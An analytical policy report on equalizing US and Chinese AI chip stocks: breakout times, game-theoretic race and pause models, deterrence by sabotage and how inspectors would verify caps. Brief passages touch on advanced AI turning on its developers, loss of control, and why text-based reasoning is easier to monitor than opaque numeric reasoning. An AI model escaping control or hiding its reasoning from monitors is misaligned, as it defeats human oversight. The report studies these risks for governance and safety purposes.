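A constant share is a reasonable assumption for chips that go missing after the agreement begins. Chips hidden beforehand are different. The AI Futures Project expects that inspectors would fail to find 1.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. With a world stock of 15 million H100e, that is 225,000, and neither route would reduce it. They would finish the example's project in about four and a half years. (The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this kind would need more than a decade,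 so the result depends heavily on how large the project is.)

Scher and colleagues emphasize that a secret breakout depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A given number is harder to rule out when the total is high. To be sure that nobody had hidden 100,000 H100e, inspectors would have to account for about 97% of a total of 3 million but 99.5% of a total of 20 million. However, leveling down also creates a diversion problem, because the leader would have to take 8.5 million H100e out of use and the follower would want proof that none of them had been hidden in a warehouse.

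Thieves would also struggle to use chips that they could not bring together. The largest successful training run on widely separated hardware has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Small thefts in many places are therefore less dangerous than having the same number of stolen chips in one place.

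### What the extra chips could do

More computing could speed up research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that solving it well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years at the speed of human researchers. Large numbers of capable AI systems might do the work much sooner, but they would need chips to run on.

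Extra chips would also let developers absorb what the post calls a "safety tax", the efficiency lost by using a safer method. For example, many current models reason in text that people can read and check. Models that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. States could ban such models and use more computing to make up for the lost performance. According to the post, if capabilities have to grow, it is better for the growth to come from chips than from algorithms, because governments can guard chips more easily than they can stop algorithms from leaking.

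The post's author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50% with a slowdown that relies on harsh limits on computing, and 20% with no slowdown. These are rough personal estimates by someone who worked on the plan. They do not isolate the effect of computing, because the 50% scenario also assumes that governments cannot distinguish safety research from other AI research and so make no exception for it.

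Forethought agrees that it is probably safer to gain capabilities from chips than from new algorithms, but leans towards starting with less computing. Governments that start with a low total can add chips later if they need them, but to reduce a high total they would have to destroy valuable data centers and factories, which they would be very reluctant to do. This is a good reason to start low while nobody knows how well inspection will work.

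The lower total of 3 million H100e would still be substantial. The world's computing would have passed that level around the middle of 2024 if it had grown steadily at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year. That much computing would support a great deal of safety research if governments gave the research priority, though they would have to take much of the computing from commercial users.

Computing could also help defenders, for instance by running AI systems that find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Even where defense eventually has the advantage, attackers might get powerful systems before defenders had secured the most important infrastructure. Some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may remain much cheaper to use than to defend against.

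The most visible losses would be civilian. In Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year, and Astral Codex Ten imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. It also notes that a long delay would leave the world exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But the scenario's growth depends on a roughly 10,000-fold increase in computing by 2040, far more than the difference between 3 million and 20 million H100e. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's level would transform society about as much as the internet did, over about twenty years. Existing models could provide much of that benefit, but people would still need chips to run them.

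Idle chips would be expensive too. At 2025 H100 prices, the 8.5 million H100e that the leader gives up would cost about $265 billion. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At the current average of 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt, that implies about $280 billion. Both figures probably overstate the loss of equipment, because used chips are worth less than new ones and the buildings could serve other purposes, but they leave out the income the chips would have earned.

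Investors might react badly to either route. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, who favors dismantling the chip supply chain, guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as dismantling would. If that is roughly right, a substantial part of the economic shock would come from the decision to slow AI at all.

### Can equal levels be too low?

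Nuclear strategists have long warned that small equal forces can be less stable than large ones. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin considered how much a violation matters at different sizes of permitted forces. A state that secretly keeps 20 extra missiles gains almost nothing if each side is allowed 1,000, but has three times its rival's force if each is allowed 10.

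Small forces are also easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Myth of Overkill* sets out a Cold War calculation in which an attack destroys 90% of a country's forces, only 30% of the rest work, and defenses stop 70% of those. On these assumptions, a country with 10,000 warheads could deliver about 90 in retaliation, while a country with 100 could expect to deliver fewer than one.

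Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito developed this idea mathematically in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984). In their model, when both sides have many missiles, each can survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in return, so neither attacks. When both have few, an attacker may destroy enough of the other's missiles to make retaliation bearable. Equal cuts can therefore move two states from stability into danger.

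This does not mean that more weapons are always safer. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control to reduce the risk of war, its consequences and the cost of preparing for it. Having fewer weapons serves the last two aims more obviously than the first. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling argued that a measure's effect on stability is unlikely to depend closely on whether it involves more weapons or fewer.

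Small violations also matter less when the cap on chips is higher. Hidden chips totaling 225,000 H100e would equal 15% of a 1.5 million cap but only about 2% of a 10 million cap. One reply in the discussion of Plan A similarly argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage in a world full of data centers but might matter in one that had dismantled its chip industry.

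Yet a larger relative advantage does not always make a breakout more dangerous. With a cap of 1.5 million H100e, a state that added 225,000 hidden H100e would finish the example's project in 7 months instead of 8, and its rival would still have a margin of three months. The state would have to hide 1.5 million, as much as its entire declared stock, to eliminate that margin. With a cap of 10 million, the margin is negative even if nobody hides anything. With a cap of only 100,000 each, a state hiding 225,000 would have more than three times its rival's computing but would still need about three years. The rival would have plenty of time to act, but it would have to rely on sanctions or sabotage because it could not win a race.

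The argument about retaliation is much harder to apply to chips. Warheads deter an attack because enough of them survive to punish the attacker, and it is unclear that chips do anything similar. A state whose rival breaks out can use its own chips to race or to strengthen its defenses, but neither is a threat to retaliate, and neither may help if the rival loses control of the system it builds.

Deterrence could instead rest on a threat to destroy a violator's data centers. But Forethought points out that fear of retaliation, which stops nuclear states from attacking, could in this case stop a state from punishing a violation, because the violator could destroy that state's data centers in return.

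Chips also endanger their owners in a way that warheads mostly do not. Kokotajlo considers it extremely unlikely that a country's nuclear weapons would start exploding on its own territory, but more likely than not that advanced AI built under current conditions would turn on its developers. Two states with large nuclear arsenals might keep the peace for decades without using them, but if both used large chip stocks to break out, each would risk losing control of the AI it built.

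Schelling worried about the advantage of striking first, which makes war more likely even when both sides have it. With 10 million H100e each, either state could finish a breakout almost three months before the other could stop it, so each would have a reason to move first. In this respect, large equal chip stocks resemble missiles suited to a surprise attack more than missiles that can survive one.

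## Whether closely matched rivals are safer

Leveling down and leveling up are both based on the assumption that an agreement is more stable when neither state can get ahead of the other. There are good reasons to think so, but several formal models of technology races suggest that rivals can take the greatest risks when they know they are closely matched.

### Why parity might help

A state that expects a rival to pull far ahead may act before that happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two nuclear examples. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher and ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Fear of coming second can also make a state less careful with its own technology. In theory, it is worth delaying a risky and irreversible investment,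 but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of losing eliminates the value of waiting. In its model, rivals deploy advanced AI early no matter how large the shared catastrophe might be. Parity would remove some of this pressure if it convinced each state that it could wait without falling behind.

The nuclear examples also suggest a risk in leveling up. In both, the state that considered attacking was ahead and feared a rival that was catching up. A rapid Chinese buildup, even one both governments had agreed to, could create the same fear in Washington while it was under way.

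Parity also gives the follower a reason to sign, since it would no longer face a much better-equipped rival if the agreement collapsed.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states deciding when to deploy a technology that could harm both. Waiting gives the states time to learn how to make it safer. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower takes more risks with safety because that gives it the best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. But if hostility is only moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, it doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than parity.

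China looks more like the capable follower, since the usual estimates put its companies months behind the American ones. It is harder to say whether the two governments are hostile enough for the first result to apply, because the model has no scale of hostility on which to place them.

### Why a close race can be more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reach a less comfortable result with a simpler model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

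Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gives up only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which requires

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

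The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With maximum enmity, a gap of 0.5 leads to a 50% chance of disaster and a gap of 0.1 to a 90% chance. If the two teams are equal, neither takes any precautions.

In many cases, a race is more dangerous when the teams know the gap between them. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. The risk of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. If an agreement with inspectors and a common cap collapsed into a race, the two states would start with similar capabilities and know it.

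This model has an unrealistic feature: the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(*dk*₁) / (e^(*dk*₁) + e^(*dk*₂))

where *d* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1 in *k*, a state wins about 52% of the time if *d* is 1, 73% if *d* is 10 and over 99% if *d* is 50. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains little, and even equal rivals choose high levels of safety. When it is very high, the earlier model's result returns and the leader's safety depends on the gap.

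In the model, when capabilities become public, states compete less if they discover a wide gap but cut their precautions to win if they discover they are close. The loss of precaution outweighs the reduced competition only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the main numerical example. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states spend less on safety if the loser's program can cause a disaster too, because each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. This would apply to two states breaking out of an AI agreement, since either one's program could cause a disaster.

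Some history fits the model. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. But in the missile race of the same years, secrecy led the United States to build rapidly to catch up with a rival it was in fact leading. The Soviet government had exaggerated its missile force, and the US Air Force believed it. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Inspection would have calmed that race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the argument, so the cases don't test it.

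How much this matters for AI depends on how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and everyone knows how resources turn into results. Training a larger model by familiar methods fits that description, but research that needs a new idea doesn't. A race between equals would therefore be more dangerous if breakout mainly required a large training run.

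These models apply equally to leveling down and leveling up. They also describe a race that has already begun, so neither estimates how an agreement would affect the chance of a race starting. An agreement could make a race less likely but more reckless if it happened.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States may not need equal numbers of chips if each can sabotage the other's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain dominance would face sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to missile strikes on its data centers. They think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

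A follower with a seventh of the leader's chips could make such a threat, so deterrence doesn't require parity. It does require enough time to notice the project and damage it, and a large chip stock would shorten the time available. There are also doubts about whether deterrence would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a RAND paper on the risks of preventive attack and a reply by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites Gan for the point that advances in technology could make deterrence temporary.

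### How long a pause can last

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published the model that bears most directly on parity in November 2026. He asks how long two states would voluntarily keep an agreement to pause AI development when either could secretly resume. Capability *F* runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows according to

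d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) · (*xK*)^ε

where *K* is the stock of computing, *x* is the share devoted to capability research, and φ(*F*) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold between the two milestones because better AI systems speed up the work. With an elasticity ε of 0.5 and computing that doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every year. A developer at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

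The follower also learns from the leader. Its capability *F*ᴮ grows according to

d*F*ᴮ/d*t* = own research + δ(*F* − *F*ᴮ)

The last term is *diffusion*, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower. In the baseline, it closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows and relies more on its own slow research. A follower six months behind therefore takes 12 months to catch up.

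Gan took both of those numbers from the AI Futures Project and fitted the rate of diffusion to them, so the 81% isn't a measurement. Scher and colleagues estimated a catch-up time about half as long.

The *response window* is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program (zero in the baseline). The leader must detect a secret breakout within this window, and the margin defined earlier is the time left after detection. The window shrinks during the pause even if both states comply, because their chip stocks keep growing and a later breakout would have more computing power. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

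The agreement has to deter a breakout in that time. The model gives each outcome a value for each state:

- If both comply, each gets 2.5.
- If one breaks out and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6.
- If both race, each gets 1.0.

A state that catches its rival cheating in time will resume racing, because it prefers racing to waiting. Compared with a race, a cheater therefore gains 2.2 if it escapes detection and nothing if it is caught, while a state that complies gains 1.5. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of escape falls to 1.5/2.2, or about 68%.

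Monitoring at rate *m* produces an average of *m* findings per month while someone is cheating. The chance of escaping for a whole window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. If the window is halved, the states need twice as much monitoring. They must also be willing to pay for it. Monitoring costs each state 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The baseline window falls below this after 18.9 months, and cooperation then costs more than it is worth.

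### When the follower has more chips

Gan repeats the calculation for rivals that are more closely matched. When rivals differ in capability, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up. That definition doesn't work for equals, because any secret progress would put the cheater ahead at once. He therefore assumes that a breakout succeeds only when it opens a *decisive lead*, defined as the progress a full-speed program would make in a given number of months at the start.

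| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Window after 24 months | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, baseline | 12.0 | 5.74 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, own research at 42% of the leader's speed | 7.6 | 2.60 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, with the leader's computing | 4.4 | 1.22 | Never starts |
| Equal capability and computing, any lead is decisive | 0 | 0 | Never starts |
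| Equal, decisive lead of 6 months | 6.0 | 1.71 | Never starts |
| Equal, decisive lead of 9 months | 9.0 | 2.72 | 5.7 |
| Equal, decisive lead of 12 months | 12.0 | 3.86 | 12.4 |
| Equal, decisive lead of 18 months | 18.0 | 6.52 | 22.8 |

Giving the follower the leader's computing power cuts its catch-up time from 12.0 months to 4.4, so deterrence needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline price, the two states would never start cooperating. The comparison probably understates the effect, because this follower gains nothing through diffusion and would catch up even sooner if it could also copy the leader's methods.

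The baseline follower is much weaker than China. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which, with an elasticity of 0.5, corresponds to only 1.7% of the leader's computing. On published estimates, China has roughly 14% to 20% as many chips, in H100e, as the United States. The follower in the second row of the table runs at 42% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to about 18% of its computing, so that row matches China better than the first, and cooperation would last less than three months. This is a rough inference, since a national chip count doesn't show how much computing goes into frontier research.

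The model also gives a reason to favor parity. By default, each state expects to have half of the strategic control after a race. If the leader expects 55% and the follower 45%, the follower has less to gain from a pause and more reason to break out, and cooperation ends after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. With a 60–40 split, it lasts only 2.9 months. If two states have equal windows and differ only in these shares, the critical window is shortest when the split is even.

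A more equal split of chips would therefore make the follower's expected share fairer, which helps, but also speed up its breakout, which hurts. Gan doesn't connect the two effects, so his model can't show which is larger. Leveling down might avoid this tradeoff, because it would improve the follower's prospects in a race without giving it more chips for a breakout.

Gan describes the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring as illustrative inputs, and the results depend heavily on them, so the dates are not forecasts. Halving the monitoring cost keeps cooperation going until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents cooperation altogether. Halving it would also allow an agreement to start with a follower that has as much computing power as the leader, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months. The baseline agreement would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months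 to restart its program, and at month 25.5 if both states verifiably did the same safety research during the pause.

Deterrence is also fairly weak in this model. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater still has a 68% chance of success, and at the start of the pause the average time to a finding is about 31 months. The agreement holds only because both governments correctly calculate that cheating isn't worth the risk. Strong protection against a miscalculation would require far more monitoring.

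It is also unclear what a breakout would achieve. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the stationary leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it still reaches the final milestone first, because the follower has lost its source of diffusion and has far less computing power. The breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The model fixes the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months. If growing chip stocks shorten that window as well, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

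### Freezing growth or lowering the level

In Gan's model, chips always accumulate. Some scenarios slow the follower. For example, halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. No scenario cuts or freezes the leader's stock, so the paper doesn't test leveling down. It also doesn't test leveling up to a fixed cap.

The equation for equal rivals makes it possible to estimate both. If computing stays constant during the pause and the breakout, the window becomes

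*w* = (e^(γΔ) − 1) / (γκ)

Here Δ is the decisive lead in months, γ is the original growth rate of research capacity (ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month), and κ is the research capacity of the frozen stock relative to the leader's starting level. With an elasticity of 0.5, κ is the square root of the ratio of the frozen stock to the leader's starting stock. In the worked example, leveling down leaves both states with 15% of the leader's starting stock, so κ is 0.39.

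For a decisive lead of 12 months, this gives a window of 17.3 months at the leader's level. The window is longer than 12 months because the decisive lead assumes growing computing, and a program with a fixed stock takes longer to do the same research. At 15% of the leader's level, the window is 44.7 months. The same method works for a follower that starts six months behind, gets nothing through diffusion and has to draw level. All the figures below come from arithmetic on the paper's equations and do not appear in the paper.

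| What a breakout must achieve | Window with both stocks frozen at the leader's level (months) | Window with both frozen at 15% of it (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Equals, decisive lead of 12 months | 17.3 | 44.7 |
| Equals, decisive lead of 9 months | 11.8 | 30.5 |
| Equals, decisive lead of 6 months | 7.2 | 18.5 |
| Follower six months behind draws level | 5.1 | 13.1 |

A freeze matters more than the level in one respect, because a freeze at either level stops the window from shrinking. Suppose both states start at 15% of the leader's level, but their stocks keep doubling every six months. With a decisive lead of 12 months, the window starts at 22 months and falls below the critical 6.89 months after about 29 months. If both states start at the leader's level, it does so after 12.4 months. The lower start delays this by only the 16 months that the stocks need to grow back.

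If a breakout needs a 12-month lead, equal rivals might be able to keep many chips, since even at the leader's level the window is two and a half times the critical window. But the lower level still makes the agreement safer and less burdensome to monitor. Minimum monitoring would use up about 40% of each state's gain from cooperation at the leader's level, compared with 15% at the lower one. If the states instead did as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, a cheater's chance of escape would be 38% at the leader's level and 8% at the lower one.

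The level at which stocks are equalized becomes crucial when a smaller advance is enough to be decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, freezing stocks at the leader's level leaves a window barely longer than the critical one, and a one-month delay in responding would make it too short. For a follower that has to make up only six months, the window is already too short. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the common cap in that case would have to be below about 54% of the leader's starting stock. Raising the follower to the leader's full level would fail even if no one added another chip.

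Leveling down can begin with a freeze on both sides, followed by cuts, but leveling up can freeze only the leader at first, because the follower has to keep growing until it reaches the cap. In the table's last row, that growth would reduce the leader's window from 13.1 months to 5.1, and the window would fall below the critical value before the follower had finished building.

All of these windows depend on the freeze continuing despite the breakout. If a cheater could immediately resume doubling its stock every six months, a decisive lead of 12 months would take 12 months to reach from the leader's level and 22 from the lower one. A state with large chip factories might increase its stock even faster from a low base. Progress in algorithms would also shorten the windows, but the pause in Gan's model stops capability research entirely.

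The worked example gave a much less favorable result for high equal stocks, with a breakout time of 1.2 months when each side had 10 million H100e. It assumed that the forbidden project was small compared with the leader's stock, whereas a 12-month decisive lead implies a large project. If the project is that large, freezing growth might be enough, and negotiators could accept a fairly high cap. But if the leader could finish it in a month or two with its present computing, a freeze at that level would leave the danger in place.

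## What inspectors would have to check

A common cap protects the two governments only if each can confirm that the other is keeping to it. In the worked example, the two stocks differ by 8.5 million H100e, so inspectors would have to track that amount whether it is removed from the leader's data centers (leveling down) or added to the follower's (leveling up). Leveling up is easier to check in one respect, because new chips come from a few known factories, while existing ones are already spread across thousands of buyers and sites.

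### Taking chips out of use

Leveling down starts with a full declaration of what the leader has. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. States would list each group's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and the connections between them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead, so that inspectors could watch it.

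New deliveries could make the register obsolete before anyone finished it. At its estimated rate for 2026, Nvidia alone would make about 7.6 million H100e in 120 days, five times the follower's stock in the example. Inspectors would therefore need to be in the chip factories from the first day. Scher and colleagues propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

The leader must then prove that its surplus is gone. Destruction is the easiest method to verify because inspectors need to see it only once. Under the MIRI draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage the parts without permission.

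A government that doubts the agreement will last would rather store its surplus chips, but stored chips are still breakout capacity. Suppose the leader keeps 1.5 million H100e running, puts 8.5 million in a guarded warehouse, and could have them all working again two months after expelling the guards. It would complete 3 million chip-months of the project in those two months and the other 9 million in less than one more. Its breakout time would be 2.9 months instead of 8, which is shorter than the four months the response takes. Breakout would take longer than the response only if reinstalling the chips took more than about 3.3 months. Inspectors would have to check whether the leader had also removed the racks, cooling and power connections, because they could not judge from a count of crates how fast it could reinstall the chips.

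The leader could also keep the surplus running but make it much less useful for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting the bandwidth in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still run existing models for customers, since the text they produce takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code. They would need continuing physical access, though, and the limit would add little to breakout time if the leader could remove it in a few days.

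Finding undeclared chips is harder than any of this. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For small sites, inspectors would depend on sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians, most of which they can get only with the help of the government they are inspecting. If that government were undermining the search, inspectors would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

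Inspectors would also need to check the follower's stock, even though the follower gives nothing up. Investigators have found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e in China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about a quarter of the roughly 1.2 million China bought legally or made itself. Adding Epoch's range for smuggling gives a total of 1.5 million to 2.8 million. A cap set at "the Chinese level" could therefore mean a breakout time of 8 months or only 4.3 months, which is barely longer than the time needed to respond. It would also reward a follower for understating its stock, since the false figure would lower the leader's limit. Negotiators could avoid this by writing a fixed number into the agreement, although the follower would still gain from any chips it kept off the register.

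### Adding chips under supervision

Leveling up needs the same baseline for both states. A follower that understated its stock would receive more new chips than it was due, and a leader that understated its own would keep an advantage above the cap.

After that, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Scher and colleagues would have them start with the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are running at a declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors following chips over searching for data centers, because covert sites may be hard to detect and the supply chain is narrow.

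The United States would know a good deal about any chips that American companies sold to China under the agreement, but much less about Huawei's production, so it would want inspectors in Chinese factories. China would want the same access to Nvidia's suppliers, since leveling up works only if the leader stops growing while the follower builds. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, which neither government could easily treat as an ordinary party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues point to a solution from nuclear inspection, where Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

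Once the follower reaches the cap, inspectors would have to confirm that both sides have stopped growing. Chip factories would still have to run to replace chips that wear out. If chips last five years, two states with 10 million H100e each would need 4 million H100e of replacements a year, compared with 600,000 for two states with 1.5 million each. Inspectors would have to match every delivery with the destruction of an equal amount of computing power, not just an equal number of chips, because a Google TPUv7 has more than twice the computing power of an H100. If 1% of the replacements went missing, that would be 40,000 H100e a year at the higher cap and 6,000 at the lower one.

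### Who would bear the intrusion

Most of the chips to count are in the United States when an agreement starts, whether the negotiators choose to level down or level up. In the example, the leader has 87% of the two states' combined stock, so most of the monitoring would take place on its territory. The same is true in the MIRI scenario, where the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips.

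Under leveling down, the leader faces a large, intrusive operation at the start, but once it has destroyed its surplus, inspectors have to check only 1.5 million H100e on each side. Under leveling up, the leader's 10 million H100e stay under inspection for as long as the agreement lasts, and the follower's inspection burden grows to match. Inspectors would eventually have to watch 20 million H100e on an ongoing basis instead of 3 million, almost seven times as many.

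But counting chips at known sites is less intrusive than searching for unknown ones, and the search would probably fall more heavily on China. American officials already suspect that China has large numbers of smuggled chips, and nobody has a reliable total to check a Chinese declaration against. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject a system that relies on voluntary declarations.

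In the United States, the intrusion would fall mainly on a few companies. Some critics of Plan A called its chip tracking a "global panopticon". In reply, Astral Codex Ten cites a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley respond to ordinary regulatory proposals by insisting that only a world dictatorship could enforce them. Hardly anyone owns more than 16 H100s, so the MIRI draft would directly affect few private citizens except AI researchers, whom inspectors would interview.

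### What a small hidden remainder could do

Suppose the leader hides 150,000 H100e, 1.5% of its original 10 million. Those chips alone would take 80 months to finish the example's project. In an open breakout, the leader could add them to its declared stock.

| Common cap (H100e) | Hidden remainder as a share of the cap | Breakout time without it (months) | Breakout time with it (months) | Hidden chips needed to eliminate the margin |
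|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.5% | 1.20 | 1.18 | None, as the margin is already negative |
| 3 million | 5% | 4.0 | 3.8 | None, as the margin is already zero |
| 1.5 million | 10% | 8.0 | 7.3 | 1.5 million |
| 150,000 | 100% | 80 | 40 | 2.85 million |

The hidden chips shorten the breakout by about half a day at the leader's level and by three weeks at the follower's level. Under a cap of 150,000, they halve it.

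In 1960, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that nuclear arms agreements need more inspection as they permit fewer weapons. This fits Schelling and Halperin's point that a given violation matters more when permitted forces are small. The table's second column shows the same pattern.

The last column favors leveling down, because a lower cap leaves the rival more time to respond. Wiesner's argument therefore holds fully only if racing is the only response to a breakout. If governments are willing to use sanctions or sabotage, leveling down makes a given number of hidden chips less dangerous, even though they make up a larger share of the total.

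A lower cap also gives inspectors more time. Suppose they visited each data center every 90 days, the longest interval Scher and colleagues would allow between updates of the register. A state with 10 million H100e could start and finish the project between two visits. A state with 1.5 million would have to hide the project during at least two visits. Inspection has to be more accurate under leveling down but faster under leveling up. In Gan's model, likewise, halving the response window doubles the monitoring required. At the leader's level, periodic visits would be almost useless, and inspectors would need to know at all times what the chips were doing.

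### How ready the methods are

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that governments can control where chips go or build checks into the chips themselves. The first approach is much closer to ready. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could visit data centers now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Most of the other methods in that report still need years of research, but it argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

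In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report, Harack (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They would have to install specialized monitoring hardware and build a data center that both sides had checked and trusted. Inspectors could rerun a sample of a state's declared work there and see whether the results matched. Harack is less hopeful about AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, where he expects severe political obstacles.

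The most detailed comparison of verification methods is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
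| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain and states might have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other signals to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain and the analysis needs trusted computers |
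| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Nearly ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple and familiar, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Already in use, but adversarial and hard for third parties to check |

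Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one approach could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. But they expect that states could get around the three technical approaches until researchers solve the remaining problems. The paper deals with rules on how states use thousands of chips over several months, whereas a common cap raises the simpler question of how many chips each state has. A meter can measure only the chips it is attached to, so inspectors would probably depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to find chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

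This favors leveling down if an agreement has to start soon. Inspectors could use existing methods to count chips, watch their destruction and interview staff, and the long breakout time would give them some room for error. Leveling up would end with breakout times so short that inspectors would need continuous technical monitoring, which is not ready yet. But a buildup takes years, and the technology could mature by then.

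How long that would take is uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for chip security that could withstand a capable government, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after it appeared. They think existing chips could be retrofitted in one to two years if inspectors already knew where they were. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years. These are all forecasts for systems nobody has tested against a determined state. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for many more teams to build trial systems, and compares the task to the government programs that developed ways to detect nuclear tests.

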